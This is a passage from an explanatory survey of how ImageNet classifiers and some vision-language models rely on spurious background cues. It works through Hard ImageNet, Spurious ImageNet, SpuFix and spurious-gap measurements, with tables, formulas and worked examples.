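| ConViT | 79.9% | 60.1% | 60.0% | 55.9% | 85.7% | 16.7% |
| VGG16 | 71.8% | 46.6% | 41.4% | 42.9% | 76.7% | 3.4% |
| DenseNet-161 | 57.7% | 37.1% | 30.1% | 29.7% | 78.7% | 2.7% |

The two transformers, Swin and ConViT, stayed above half, but the two convolutional networks didn't. The silhouette can't explain much of this, because hiding it with a grey box lowered accuracy by at most about 7 points.

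The contrast with RIVAL10 is harder to interpret because RIVAL10's objects fill more of the picture. Removing them leaves less background and makes the picture stranger, so some of the difference comes from how much of the picture is left rather than how strongly the setting suggests the class.

Moayeri and colleagues also gave DeiT and ResNet-50 a new final layer that chooses only among the 15 classes. With the object removed, DeiT was right 80% to 84% of the time and ResNet-50 67% to 76%, compared with 6.7% for guessing. These figures are weaker evidence of shortcut reliance than the earlier ones, even though they look worse, because hockey pucks, for example, are the only one of the 15 classes that belongs on an ice rink, and a model can choose that class from the ice alone.

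A network also has to choose one of its labels even when the object is missing, and "hockey puck" may be the most sensible one for a picture of hockey players without a puck. Moayeri and colleagues therefore also looked at the probability the networks gave to the original class, which could have fallen sharply even when the chosen label stayed the same. The probabilities showed the same contrast between the two collections.

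A network that names a missing object may still be able to recognise the object itself. When Moayeri and colleagues greyed out the backgrounds of RIVAL10 images instead of the objects, transformers did well, and only their features allowed a new final layer to classify these pictures accurately. So a network may be able to use either the object or its surroundings. RIVAL10's objects are easy to see, though, so the result may not hold for less visible objects such as hockey pucks.

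### Noise and heatmaps on the same photographs

Two other Hard ImageNet tests leave the object in place. The first is relative foreground sensitivity (RFS), which is calculated like relative core sensitivity but with hand-drawn outlines instead of core masks. With their new final layers, DeiT scored −0.19 and ResNet-50 scored −0.18 at $\sigma = 0.25$, so noise on the background did more damage than noise on the object. Both scored even lower at $\sigma = 0.5$. VGG16, with its original final layer, scored 0.80 on the RIVAL10 photographs and −0.53 on Hard ImageNet.

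Region size affects these scores, as it did for the drake, so Moayeri and colleagues repeated the test with equal total noise on the object and the background. Scores on Hard ImageNet were still lower than on RIVAL10, except at low noise levels, where the networks with new final layers scored about the same on both.

The second test uses Grad-CAM, which makes a heatmap of the regions that matter most for a network's answer. The researchers kept the hottest parts of each map and measured their overlap with the object, using the same intersection over union as in the workers' exam. The average overlap was 0.21 for DeiT and 0.18 for ResNet-50, lower than on RIVAL10. But a coarse heatmap will overlap poorly with any small object. If the object covers 5% of the picture and the hot region covers 20%, the score can't exceed 0.25, even when the object lies entirely within the hot region.

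Overlap is also a poor way to compare networks. In the RIVAL10 study, it was similar for models whose RFS differed widely, and Moayeri and colleagues concluded that heatmaps may give an incomplete picture. Heatmaps are more useful for finding examples of shortcuts. In the Hard ImageNet photographs with the least overlap, networks respond to the gymnast instead of the beam, the dogs instead of the sled, and the other keys instead of the space bar. *Token Based Detection* (2026) applies a related idea to vision transformers by finding the patches that matter most to a network and checking whether they fall inside the object's bounding box. It reports that several models rely strongly on cues other than the object.

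Moayeri and colleagues tried to reduce this reliance by retraining only the final layer. They combined Core Risk Minimization with a balanced training set, in which half the images had strong spurious cues and half had weak ones. Retraining lowered ResNet-50's accuracy on images with a grey box over the object from 69.4% to 63.6%, as intended, but also lowered its accuracy on untouched photographs from 94.3% to 91.3%. DeiT's accuracy with the grey box fell from 80.5% to 77.0%, with almost no loss on untouched photographs. The effects may be small because retraining left everything before the final layer unchanged.

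### Small objects near the edge

Moayeri and colleagues think networks learn the setting in these classes because the objects are small and often off-centre. A hockey puck is tiny, a ski is so thin that a square picture of it is mostly snow, and a snorkel usually appears with a much larger swimmer.

The standard preparation of test photographs, which resizes each one and keeps only a square from the middle, makes this worse. In RIVAL10, this cropping removes at most a quarter of an object, but in Hard ImageNet it sometimes removes the whole object. The network's input then doesn't contain the object even when the photograph is "untouched", so deleting the object makes no difference. Training usually involves random crops, which probably cut out small objects too. When they do, the network is trained to give the object's label to the background, such as "hockey puck" for a patch of ice.

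Size and position don't explain every class. Howler monkeys and baseball players are fairly large and central, but Moayeri and colleagues suspect that their backgrounds, dense leaves and a baseball field, are very easy to recognise. Patios are also large, but they usually appear with patio furniture, which may help models identify them.

Fatima, Jung and Keuper (2025), in *Corner Cases*, tested the explanation on all 1,000 ImageNet classes. They scored each class for size (the average share of the picture inside the object's box) and centre (higher the closer the box is to the middle). The box fills about half the picture on average. Two Hard ImageNet classes had the lowest scores, "balance beam" for size and "volleyball" for centre.

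They then removed the objects and used a program to fill the holes with invented background, a process called inpainting. They measured how often ConvNeXt-Base, a convolutional network, still gave the original label. As expected, it did so more often in classes with small, off-centre objects, but the correlation was weak. Fatima and colleagues point out that classes also differ in difficulty for other reasons.

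Inpainting may also have distorted the result. Xiao and colleagues avoided it in 2020 because a program trained on photographs might fill a hole in a flower with an insect, putting back the object the researchers had removed.

### Moving an object into the corner

Classes such as volleyball and toyshop differ in more than object size, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of size. Fatima and colleagues therefore changed the size and position of the same objects. For their dataset, Hard-Spurious-ImageNet, they cut out each object's bounding box, resized it and pasted it onto an inpainted background 224 pixels wide. The object was 56, 84 or 112 pixels wide, so it filled between a sixteenth and a quarter of the picture. They placed it in the centre or the top right corner, on its own background or one from another class. Each of the 12 combinations has 50 test pictures per class.

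| Network and object width | Own background, centre | Own background, corner | Other background, centre | Other background, corner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-Base, 112 pixels | 79.8% | 76.5% | 67.4% | 60.9% |
| ConvNeXt-Base, 84 pixels | 74.4% | 70.1% | 50.8% | 46.5% |
| ConvNeXt-Base, 56 pixels | 59.6% | 50.1% | 20.2% | 15.0% |
| ResNet-50, 112 pixels | 72.4% | 70.2% | 55.9% | 55.6% |
| ResNet-50, 84 pixels | 62.2% | 56.8% | 23.4% | 24.2% |
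| ResNet-50, 56 pixels | 45.8% | 36.7% | 11.8% | 6.8% |

On ordinary photographs, ConvNeXt-Base scored 85.9% and ResNet-50 80.2%. Some of the losses in the table occur because small objects are harder to recognise on any background, so the difference in score between the two backgrounds is more informative about shortcuts. For ConvNeXt-Base with the object in the centre, this difference grew from 12 points at the largest size to 24 and then 39 points at the smallest. So the smaller the object, the more the model's answer depends on the background. Position mattered less than size. Moving the smallest object into the corner of its own background lowered ConvNeXt-Base's score by 9.5 points, while shrinking a central object from the largest size to the smallest lowered it by 20.

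In a second version, Fatima and colleagues took backgrounds only from classes that ConvNeXt-Base often named without the object, such as "snorkel" and "gondola". The objects came from classes whose recognition depends strongly on the object, mostly dog breeds. ConvNeXt-Base recognised 83.2% of the largest central objects on their own backgrounds, but 45.4% on the new backgrounds, and 17.0% when the objects were in the corner. ResNet-50 recognised none of the smallest objects in the corner.

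A model that is more accurate on ordinary photographs can be less accurate when an object appears on another class's background. Fatima and colleagues compared a basic ResNet-50 with one whose training included heavily altered pictures, such as blends of two photographs. The second model was more accurate on ordinary photographs (80.3% against 76.1%), but less accurate on objects of every size in the corner of another class's background. For the largest objects, it scored 36.4% against 46.6%.

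Further training on this kind of picture, with equal numbers from all 12 combinations, raised ResNet-50's accuracy on the hardest combination from 6.8% to 54.5%. Many of the smallest objects must therefore contain enough detail to be identified. But the pasted boxes have visible edges and appear in only two places, so the network may partly have learned to detect a pasted rectangle, which wouldn't help it recognize a real puck on real ice.

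The boxes also include some of the original surroundings. When Fatima and colleagues pasted only the object, using computer-generated outlines, ConvNeXt-Base's accuracy on the largest central objects fell from 79.8% to 67.8% on the original backgrounds and from 67.4% to 42.9% on other backgrounds. They attribute the drop to inaccurate outlines, especially for thin objects such as insects, but losing the surroundings inside the box could also have contributed. If so, the main results understate how much the networks rely on context.

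### Can edited pictures be trusted?

Unnatural images are a bigger problem for some of these tests than for others. If accuracy falls when an object is moved to a new background, the pasting itself may be the cause, as Xiao and colleagues' control shows. Editing is a less likely explanation when a network still predicts "hockey puck" after the puck has been removed, because a grey rectangle doesn't suggest a puck. Unnatural images should mostly make a network fail, so these results may even understate how well a network can classify from the surroundings alone.

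Using several kinds of editing also helps, because each leaves different traces. Moayeri and colleagues' three removal methods gave similar results. *How Far Is Too Far?* (2026) takes the same approach to pictures that contain only the object, placing it on black, white and random-noise backgrounds. *ImageNet-BG* (Piekarek and Szyc, 2025) provides 434,121 images for testing more generally how well networks cope with background changes.

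The Hard ImageNet results are also limited by the choice of classes. All 15 were selected because crowd workers judged that one robust ResNet-50 relied on spurious features for them. They make up 1.5% of ImageNet's classes and are likely to be among its worst cases, so "more than half" is weak evidence about a typical class. However, six other networks also kept naming the missing objects, so the selection doesn't just reflect a quirk of that ResNet-50. Fatima and colleagues' search, which used a different network and no crowd labels, also picked out "snorkel" and "volleyball" as being among the classes most dependent on their backgrounds.

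## Is a spurious feature alone enough to trigger a label?

A photograph of a bird feeder taken when no bird was there needs no editing, so it avoids the traces that removing an object leaves behind. Neuhaus and colleagues (2022, revised 2023) built their test around such photographs. If a classifier labels one "hummingbird", the feeder is a harmful spurious feature, because it triggers the label by itself.

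They tested this on four ImageNet classifiers: the robust ResNet-50 where they had found the cues, and three ordinary networks (ResNeXt-101, EfficientNet-B5 and ConvNeXt-B). For each cue they illustrate, they found photographs that all four misclassified in the same way. The networks labelled feeders "hummingbird", graffiti "freight car" and leaves "koala". Because the researchers searched for photographs that all four got wrong, these examples show that such mistakes exist, but not how common they are.

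In these cases the label has spread beyond its class, which Neuhaus and colleagues call a spurious class extension. Networks can also confuse classes that share a cue, and they label many fountains "fireboat" because of their jets of water. One cue can cause both mistakes. Hummingbird feeders have parts that imitate flowers, and flowers also appear with bees, so the networks label some photographs of bees on a feeder "hummingbird".

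As with the missing hockey pucks, the classifier has to output one of its labels, and ImageNet has no class for bird feeders. But this doesn't explain the errors on fountains and bees, because the correct label was available.

Mistakes of this kind also occur on ordinary test images. *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet* (2024) counts an error as a spurious correlation if the wrong label and a correct label belong to classes that often appear together. Spurious correlations explained up to 15% of the best models' errors on artifacts (man-made objects). The count includes only cues that are ImageNet classes, so it would exclude an error triggered by an empty feeder.

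### Finding what varies within a class

Neuhaus and colleagues found their cues with a method they call class-wise neural PCA. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions in which a set of data varies most. Here the data are the neural features' contributions to one class's logit.

For class $k$ and image $x$, they first multiply each neural feature by its weight for the class:

$$\psi_k(x) = w_k \odot \phi(x).$$

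This gives 2,048 contributions, which add up to the logit once the constant $b_k$ is included. Singla and Feizi averaged nearly the same contributions and ranked the averages. Neuhaus and colleagues instead subtracted the average over the class's training images, $\bar\psi_k$, from each image's contributions and studied the differences.

PCA then produces directions $v_1, v_2, \ldots$, each a list of 2,048 numbers. (They are the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix of the contributions.) The class's images differ most along $v_1$, and each later direction captures the most remaining variation while staying at right angles to the earlier ones. A direction can therefore combine many neural features that rise and fall together. The contribution of direction $l$ to the logit is

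$$\alpha_l(x) = s_l\, d_l(x).$$

Here $d_l(x)$ is the distance of the image from the class average along the direction. To calculate it, one multiplies each neural feature's difference from its average by the matching entry of $v_l$ and adds up the results. The factor $s_l$ is the sum of the entries of $v_l$, and it converts that distance into logit points. Adding up all the directions recovers the original logit exactly:

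$$f_k(x) = a_k + \sum_l \alpha_l(x).$$

The constant $a_k$ is the average logit of the class's training images, so it is the same for every image.

Suppose "hummingbird" depends on only two neural features, one for glass and one for red plastic, with average contributions of 0.3 and 0.2. Feeders have both materials, so the main direction might be $v_1 = (0.8, 0.6)$. In a photograph of a feeder, the contributions are 1.9 and 1.4, or 1.6 and 1.2 above average. The distance along $v_1$ is 1.6 × 0.8 + 1.2 × 0.6 = 2.0, and the entries of $v_1$ add up to 1.4, so $\alpha_1$ = 2.0 × 1.4 = 2.8. In a photograph with neither material, $\alpha_1$ is about −0.5.

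Looking at variation helps find cues like the feeder, which appear in too few photographs to rank high on average. But neural PCA can't find a cue that never varies. If every otter photograph showed water and the water always added the same amount, its effect would be part of the constant $a_k$.

### Growing a picture from grey

The directions are only lists of numbers, so the researchers need pictures to interpret them. They look at the training images with the highest $\alpha_l$, and they also generate a new image. A program starts from a plain grey picture $g$ and searches, in 200 steps, for the change $\delta$ that most increases the direction's contribution:

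$$z_l = g + \operatorname*{argmax}_{\|\delta\|_2 \le 30}\ \alpha_l(g+\delta).$$

The limit of 30 applies to the square root of the sum of the squared changes. If the program spread the changes evenly over a picture 224 pixels wide, it could alter each colour value by about 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1.

The amount of variation falls quickly after the first few directions, so Neuhaus and colleagues generated pictures for only the top 128 directions in each class. They then kept the ten pictures with the highest predicted probability for the class. The program had increased only $\alpha_l$, one term of the logit, and had not directly optimized the probability, so a confident prediction is informative.

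This step also removes many cues that are spurious but harmless. If water raises the otter logit slightly but never determines the label, its picture will get a low probability and nobody will see it. The two researchers judged the ten remaining directions per class and identified 322 spurious features in 233 classes.

### Spurious ImageNet

Neuhaus and colleagues built a test set called Spurious ImageNet to measure how much other classifiers rely on these cues. It covers 100 of the 322 features, each from a different class, with 75 photographs per feature. The photographs come from OpenImages, a public collection of about 9 million.

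For each feature, the researchers took the OpenImages photographs that at least two of their four classifiers assigned to the class and ranked them by $\alpha_l$. Two people then judged whether each top-ranked photograph contained the class object, only the spurious feature, or neither. The test set includes only photographs that both people judged to show the feature without the object.

The feature names are approximate. OpenImages has few photographs of hummingbird feeders, and many of the top-ranked photographs for that feature show red flowers. The generated picture also resembles red flowers, so the network's cue is probably broader than "feeder". *Fine-Tuning Text-To-Image Diffusion Models for Class-Wise Spurious Feature Generation* (2024) proposes generating pictures of spurious features instead of searching for them, which would help with cues that are rare in photo collections.

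### How the score works

Each class has 75 photographs that show the spurious feature without the object, and ImageNet has 50 validation images of the class. The classifier gives every image in both sets a probability of belonging to the class. The class's score is the AUC, which is the share of pairs, one image from each set, in which the validation image gets the higher probability.

Suppose a classifier gives three photographs of empty feeders hummingbird probabilities of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.1, and three photographs of hummingbirds 0.95, 0.6 and 0.3. The hummingbird at 0.95 ranks above all three feeders, the one at 0.6 above two, and the one at 0.3 above one. The classifier therefore orders 6 of the 9 pairs correctly, so its AUC is 0.67. A classifier that always gives hummingbirds the higher probability has an AUC of 1. The published figure for a model is its mean AUC over the 100 classes.

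An AUC can be high even when the classifier mislabels most of the photographs that show only the spurious feature. If every feeder scored 0.90 for "hummingbird" and every bird scored 0.95, the AUC would be 1, although the classifier would label every feeder "hummingbird". Neuhaus and colleagues found a similar case with the class "quill", whose spurious feature is handwriting. A version of ConvNeXt-L had an AUC of 0.93 for this class but labelled 71% of the photographs of handwriting "quill" according to the paper's text, or 76% according to a caption. For "puck", the AUC was 0.69 and the error rate was 100%.

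The AUC also depends on how well the classifier recognises the real object. In the feeder example, raising the scores of all three hummingbird images to 0.95 would raise the AUC from 0.67 to 1 without changing the classifier's response to feeders. Some of the difference in AUC between a weak classifier and a strong one may therefore come from better recognition of birds rather than less reliance on feeders.

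### The bias from choosing photographs that fool classifiers

Spurious ImageNet contains only photographs that at least two of the four classifiers had already mislabelled, so error rates on it don't measure how often a classifier would mislabel a feeder in ordinary use. If these networks labelled only one feeder in 20 as a hummingbird, the search would collect that one and skip the other 19. Sorting by $\alpha_l$ has a similar effect, because it favours photographs in which the cue is unusually strong.

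The selection may also put the four networks and their close relatives at a disadvantage. ConvNeXt-B, one of the four, scores 0.802, and the larger ConvNeXt-L scores 0.803. DeiT3-S, a small transformer that took no part in the selection, scores 0.851 despite being less accurate on ImageNet than both. A biased selection could be expected to have this effect, but the scores don't prove bias, and ResNet-101, which apparently took no part either, scores only 0.748.

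A network that relies on quite different shortcuts could also do well on the test, because it includes only cues that one robust ResNet-50 had learned, in photographs that classifiers available by 2023 misclassified.

Neuhaus and colleagues ran one small check without the filter. They collected ten photographs each of bird feeders, of buildings by canals (the cue for "gondola") and of American flags without a pole (the cue for "flagpole"), using neither $\alpha_l$ nor any classifier's predictions. The robust ResNet-50 gave the expected wrong label to 6, 8 and 7 of them respectively, or 21 of the 30 in total, so selection alone can't explain the errors for these classes. But these are three of the best examples, and they report the check only for the robust network, which has the lowest score of all.

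Another way to avoid the filter is to add a cue to a picture and compare the model's answers before and after. *Bridging Explainability and Embeddings* (2024) describes such a test on a CLIP model fine-tuned on ImageNet. The researchers used an image generator to draw an object of one class, first alone and then with a cue for a second class, and checked 1,000 pictures of each kind by hand. The cue significantly lowered the model's accuracy, even though the correct object was in full view and the second class was absent. The comparison shows the cue's effect, but only in generated pictures that also contain another object.

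### How training data affect the score

Neuhaus and colleagues tested several dozen models. The robust ResNet-50 had a mean AUC of 0.630, while ordinary models that had learned only from ImageNet's 1,000 classes ("ImageNet-1k") scored between 0.748 and 0.882. Scores were generally higher for models that had first trained on ImageNet-21k, a larger collection with about 21,000 classes:

| Model | ImageNet-1k only | ImageNet-21k, then ImageNet-1k | ImageNet-21k only |
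|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-L | 0.803 | 0.910 | 0.943 |
| ViT-B (AugReg) | 0.850 | 0.917 | 0.931 |
| EfficientNetV2-L | 0.851 | 0.893 | 0.929 |

A likely reason is that ImageNet-21k has separate classes for some of the cues, including flags, bird feeders and eucalyptus, so a network trained on it has to learn to tell flags from flagpoles. The models in the last column can also label a flag correctly, which takes probability away from "flagpole". The models in the middle column can no longer do this, because their final layer covers only the 1,000 classes. They still keep most of the improvement, so the earlier training must have changed more than the set of available labels.

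Training first on ImageNet-21k doesn't always help. DeiT3-S scored 0.851 without it and 0.845 with it. Neuhaus and colleagues say that later training on ImageNet-1k loses part of the benefit, and they give Swin as one example. But in their own results, Swin-B improved from 0.808 after ImageNet-21k alone to 0.877 after the further training.

Training on more photographs did not raise the score in these comparisons. A ResNet-50 whose training included a billion Instagram photographs scored 0.850, compared with 0.851 for a ResNet-50 trained only on ImageNet-1k, and the two were equally accurate. A ConvNeXt-L pretrained on LAION-2B, a collection of about two billion captioned images, scored at most 0.879, compared with 0.910 for the version pretrained on ImageNet-21k, although the LAION-2B version was slightly more accurate on ImageNet. Precise labels for the cues may matter more than the amount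 of data, though these models also differ in their training methods.

The most accurate model in the study was EVA-G, a very large transformer, with 89.8% accuracy on ImageNet and a mean AUC of 0.919. Among models limited to the 1,000 classes, a much smaller EfficientNet-B5 had the highest mean AUC, 0.924. It had also been trained on JFT-300M, a dataset of about 300 million images. More accurate models tended to have higher mean AUCs, but transformers and convolutional networks did not clearly differ.

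Some classes scored far below the averages. Even after training on ImageNet-21k, models with 1,000 classes had AUCs as low as 0.5 for classes like "bakery", "flagpole", "wing" and "pole". An AUC of 0.5 means that a photograph of a flag with no pole gets a higher flagpole probability than a photograph of a flagpole half the time.

### SpuFix

Because neural PCA splits the logit into separate contributions, one can remove a contribution without retraining the network. Neuhaus and colleagues call this SpuFix. If $\mathcal{S}_k$ is the set of directions that the researchers labelled spurious for class $k$, the corrected logit is

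$$f_k^{\text{SpuFix}}(x) = f_k(x) - \sum_{l\in\mathcal{S}_k}\max\{\alpha_l(x),\,0\}.$$

In the earlier example, the feeder added 2.8 to the hummingbird logit, and SpuFix subtracts all of it. This divides the odds of "hummingbird" by $e^{2.8}$, or about 16, so a probability of 90% falls to about 35%. For the photograph without glass or red plastic, $\alpha_1$ was −0.5, and SpuFix does not change the logit. With SpuFix, the absence of a feeder can therefore still slightly lower a classifier's hummingbird logit.

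Another network has different neural features, so the same directions won't work there. To transfer the fix, the researchers run the class's training images through both networks. For each image, they take the difference between its contributions in the new network and the class average. They multiply this by the image's $\alpha_l$ in the robust network, add up the results for all images and rescale the sum to length 1:

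$$b_l \propto \sum_{s}\big(\tilde\psi_k(x_s)-\bar{\tilde\psi}_k\big)\,\alpha_l(x_s),$$

where the tilde marks the new network. The result is the direction in which the new network's contributions shift when the feeder is prominent. If a class has several spurious features, these directions can overlap, so the method calculates their contributions jointly before removing the positive ones. All of this needs no new labels and no retraining.

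The new direction will include anything else that tends to come with the feeder in the training images. If hummingbirds at feeders usually hover with their wings spread, removing the direction could also remove some evidence from the wings. In practice, SpuFix hardly changed the accuracy of most models:

| Model | ImageNet accuracy, before and after | Mean AUC, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Robust ResNet-50 | 57.4% → 56.8% | 0.630 → 0.763 |
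| ResNet-101 | 82.8% → 82.8% | 0.748 → 0.795 |
| ConvNeXt-L (ImageNet-1k only) | 84.8% → 84.8% | 0.803 → 0.819 |
| VOLO-D5 (ImageNet-1k only) | 87.1% → 87.1% | 0.882 → 0.907 |
| ConvNeXt-L (ImageNet-21k first) | 87.0% → 87.0% | 0.910 → 0.913 |
| EVA-G | 89.8% → 89.8% | 0.919 → 0.925 |

The robust ResNet-50 improved in 95 of the 100 classes. Its AUC for "bookshop", whose spurious feature is a shop front, rose from 0.332 to 0.932. Before the fix, the network usually gave shop fronts without a bookshop a *higher* "bookshop" probability than real bookshops. Some of the accuracy it lost was not a real loss, because the network had been using the surroundings to label images in classes like "balance beam" and "puck", where the object is often missing from the cropped test image.

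For the strongest models, the gain was usually below 0.01. They had less room to improve, and the transfer may also capture only part of what a different network uses. VOLO-D5, a transformer-like model, gained 0.025, so larger gains are possible even with a different design.

SpuFix and the test set depend on the same $\alpha_l$ values, so some improvement on Spurious ImageNet is almost guaranteed. The 30 unfiltered photographs are a fairer test. On these, SpuFix reduced the robust network's errors from 21 to 7 and lowered the average probability of "flagpole" for the flag photographs from 0.70 to 0.05. There is no such check for the transferred version of SpuFix. Fatima and colleagues point out that less is known about how well such fixes work when objects vary in size and position.

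### Models from 2025 and 2026

Few published scores on this measure exist for later models. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) gives some for a vision transformer, but only for seven classes, so they aren't comparable with the averages over 100. The researchers broke down the transformer's internal values into simpler features with a sparse autoencoder, a small extra network that describes each input with only a few active features. They then used a single image per class to identify the spurious feature, such as graffiti for "freight car", and switched it off. This raised the mean AUC from 0.854 to 0.904, compared with 0.917 for SpuFix. Both methods lowered ImageNet accuracy by only 0.1 points.

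Graffiti still affects a much newer model. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (Bender, Kunz and colleagues, 2026) studies DINOv3, a large vision model trained without labels, with an added final layer that tells freight cars from passenger cars. The method changes one feature in a model's description of a photograph, generates the matching picture, and checks whether the classifier's answer flips. Changing the graffiti flipped some answers, as did changing a cue that Neuhaus and colleagues hadn't reported, a central view down a receding railway track. Retraining the classifier with pictures edited this way raised its average accuracy, over groups with and without the track view, from 96.4% to 97.2%.

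This classifier has only two labels, and the edited pictures started as photographs of trains. The experiment therefore shows that graffiti can change which of two kinds of railway car the classifier picks, but not that DINOv3 would classify a graffiti-covered wall as a freight car.

Vision-language models answer questions about images in words, so they aren't forced to choose a label and can answer "no". In *DASH*, Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein (2025) asked such models whether they could see a given object in photographs from the web that didn't contain it. The 380 objects included the 100 classes of Spurious ImageNet. For three models, an automatic search found more than 950,000 photographs that drew a wrong "yes", in over 19,000 groups of similar pictures. People checked a sample for one of the models and found that 5.2% of the photographs did contain the object and another 7.8% were ambiguous.

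These photographs were also selected because they caused failures, but the results on models that took no part in the search are still informative. On average, Llama 3.2-VL wrongly answered "yes" for 11% of them and the largest Qwen2-VL for 18%. The smaller Qwen2-VL, whose language model is about a tenth of the size, was only slightly worse at 19%. Augustin and colleagues then made a harder test from photographs that both model families had got wrong, and two people confirmed that the object was absent. GPT-4o-mini gave the wrong answer for 23.3% of them. All of these models are at least a year and a half old. *SpurLens* (2025) also tests multimodal models on the 100 classes, using cues that a language model proposed.

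Some of the wrong answers in *DASH* involve familiar cues, such as a water cannon for "fireboat" or a mountainside for "ptarmigan". Others are harder to explain. One model wrongly detected leopards in photographs of beads, and *DASH* suggests that its training data may have linked the two through "leopard beads", which have a spotted pattern.

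## How much accuracy is lost when the usual cue is missing?

A photograph of an empty feeder tests whether a cue can trigger a label without the object. A photograph of an otter on dry land tests whether the classifier still recognises the object without its usual cue, water. ImageNet already contains some otters on land, but its labels don't identify them. Wang and colleagues found them by sorting each class's images by the neural features that crowd workers had labelled spurious. For otters, this puts photographs full of water at one end of the list and those with little or no water at the other.

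This method uses unedited photographs, so it avoids the problems of the noise tests. Its drawback is that photographs of otters on land and in water may also differ in the otter's pose, its size or the lighting.

### Sorting a class by its spurious features

The score for each image is called its spuriosity. If $\mathcal{S}(c)$ is the set of neural features labelled spurious for class $c$, and $r_i(x)$ is the value of neural feature $i$ on image $x$, the spuriosity of the image is

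$$\frac{1}{|\mathcal{S}(c)|}\sum_{i\in\mathcal{S}(c)}\frac{r_i(x)-\mu_{ic}}{\sigma_{ic}},$$

where $\mu_{ic}$ and $\sigma_{ic}$ are the mean and standard deviation of that feature over the images of the class. Each term is the number of standard deviations by which the image is above or below the class average, so a feature with naturally large values can't dominate the score.

Suppose "otter" has two spurious features, water and rocks. If a photograph is 2 standard deviations above average for water and 1 below for rocks, its spuriosity is the average of the two, (2 − 1)/2 = 0.5. A photograph that is 0.5 standard deviations above average for both gets the same score, although it shows much less water. This matters only for classes with more than one spurious feature. The 630 spurious labels cover 357 classes, an average of fewer than two per class.

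A wrong label would also distort the ranking. If the disputed neural feature for "Alpine ibex" responds to the animal's leg and not to the mountain, the lowest-ranked images will be those in which the leg is hidden. Any loss of accuracy on those images would then come from a missing core feature.

### Ten images at each end

The spurious gap of a class is a model's accuracy on the ten validation images with the highest spuriosity minus its accuracy on the ten with the lowest. If a model recognises nine of the ten high-spuriosity otters and seven of the ten low-spuriosity ones, the gap is 20 percentage points.

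Wang and colleagues measured this loss for 89 models available by 2023, including convolutional networks, vision transformers, adversarially trained networks and CLIP models. Every model was less accurate on the low-spuriosity images, by an average of 10 to 30% (apparently percentage points) over the 357 classes. These averages are fairly precise because each is based on 7,140 images.

The low group doesn't always lack the cue. If only two or three of the 50 validation images for "otter" show the animal on land, the rest of the bottom ten will still show some water. When a cue is rare, some images in the high group can lack it. A feeder plainly visible in 15% of hummingbird photographs would appear in seven or eight of the 50, so the top ten would include a few without a clear one. Both problems tend to make the gap understate the effect of the cue. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the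 contrast is clearer in the training set, which has about 25 times as many images.

The two groups can also differ in ways other than the cue. For the class "lighter", the spurious cue is a flame in the dark, and Wang and colleagues note that the lighters are much easier to see in the low-spuriosity pictures. That should raise accuracy on the low group and shrink the gap. In other classes, the object may be harder to see in the low-spuriosity pictures, which would widen the gap.

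More accurate models tend to do better on both groups, so Wang and colleagues also fitted a line that predicts a model's accuracy on the low group from its accuracy on the high group. A model above the line handles missing cues better than expected. Zero-shot CLIP models were furthest above it, and adversarially trained ResNets were furthest below. Giving CLIP a new final layer trained on ImageNet removed much of this advantage. The paper's introduction names CLIP as the most biased group and adversarially trained models as the least, but this seems to be a mistake, since the detailed results and the earlier studies it cites show the opposite.

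### Does the training data matter more than the training method?

Wang and colleagues conclude that a model's biases depend far more on what it is trained on than on how it is trained. Their two main reasons are that spurious gaps had 3.1 times as much variance across classes as across models, and that the models tended to have large gaps in the same classes. The correlation between two models' gaps over the 357 classes averaged 0.69 across all pairs, so one model's gaps account for about half of the variance in another's (0.69² ≈ 0.48).

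However, the study hardly varied the training data, since all the networks except the CLIP models had learned from ImageNet. The results suggest that different training methods produce similar biases when the photographs are the same, but they don't show how much the biases would change with different photographs. Zero-shot CLIP's gaps correlated least with those of other models, as one would expect if data matters. But CLIP also learns from captions and has no final layer trained on ImageNet's labels, so its method differs as well.

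There is also a statistical reason for caution, which is an inference from the design of the study and not a published finding. Ten images are very few. If a model's true accuracy is 80% on both kinds of image, the standard error of its gap for one class is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8\times 0.2}{10}+\frac{0.8\times 0.2}{10}}\approx 0.18,$$

or about 18 points. A class with no real gap could easily appear to have one of 20 points. Some variation across classes would therefore show up even if every class had the same true gap. Chance has much less effect on the averages for models, because each covers 357 times as many images.

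Testing 89 models doesn't solve this problem because they are all evaluated on the same 20 images per class. Suppose one of the ten low-spuriosity otters is almost hidden behind a log and every model misclassifies it. This adds 10 points to every model's otter gap, although the log has nothing to do with water. The models' gaps will rise and fall together partly because the same images are difficult for all of them, which would raise the correlation even if their reliance on water differed.

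One could test this by calculating one model's gaps from five images at each end and the other model's gaps from the remaining five. A correlation that came only from individual difficult images would disappear, while one that came from the classes themselves would remain, though the smaller samples would weaken it. Wang and colleagues report that their results were stable when they changed the number of images at each end, but they still used the same images for each model in that check.

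Their other evidence comes from edited images. They took the 65 images that most activated each of the 5,000 labelled features and altered the highlighted region by turning it grey to remove colour, blurring it to remove texture, or rotating small patches of it to break up shapes. The changes in accuracy were strongly correlated (0.724) between a ResNet-50 and a small DeiT transformer. The agreement was weakest for rotated patches, which often had little effect on the transformer. This test uses more images per class, but again both networks saw the same images and had trained on ImageNet.

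Studies that change the training data while keeping the network design fixed give better evidence about the effect of data. Neuhaus and colleagues compared versions of the same network trained with and without ImageNet-21k, and most scored higher with it. It's less clear which property of the data helps. *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023) tested the idea that CLIP performs well on unusual test sets simply because its huge training collection contains similar pictures. Accuracy fell only slightly when CLIP was trained without the pictures that were more similar to the test sets than ImageNet's training pictures were, and the CLIP models still generalised much better than ImageNet models with matched performance.

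### When the cue makes accuracy worse

In 15.7% of the 357 classes, or about 56, the average gap was negative, meaning that models did better on the images without the cue. In the most striking example, "car wheel", the spurious feature is the body of the car, and accuracy was 54.2 points lower on the high-spuriosity images.

A cue can raise the logit of the correct class and still make the prediction wrong if it raises another class's logit more. Wang and colleagues call this a spurious feature collision. For example, a car's body is evidence for "car wheel", but it is stronger evidence for "sports car". Suppose a close-up of a wheel has a logit of 5 for "car wheel" and 3 for "sports car", so the classifier is correct. If more of the car comes into view, the body might add 1 to the first logit and 4 to the second. The totals are then 6 and 7, and the classifier predicts "sports car".

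Such collisions could be common, because 63.8% of the spurious features are also core for at least one other class. Because of them, a small gap doesn't prove that a classifier ignores a cue. If the cue helps on some images and pushes others towards a competing class, the two effects can cancel out.

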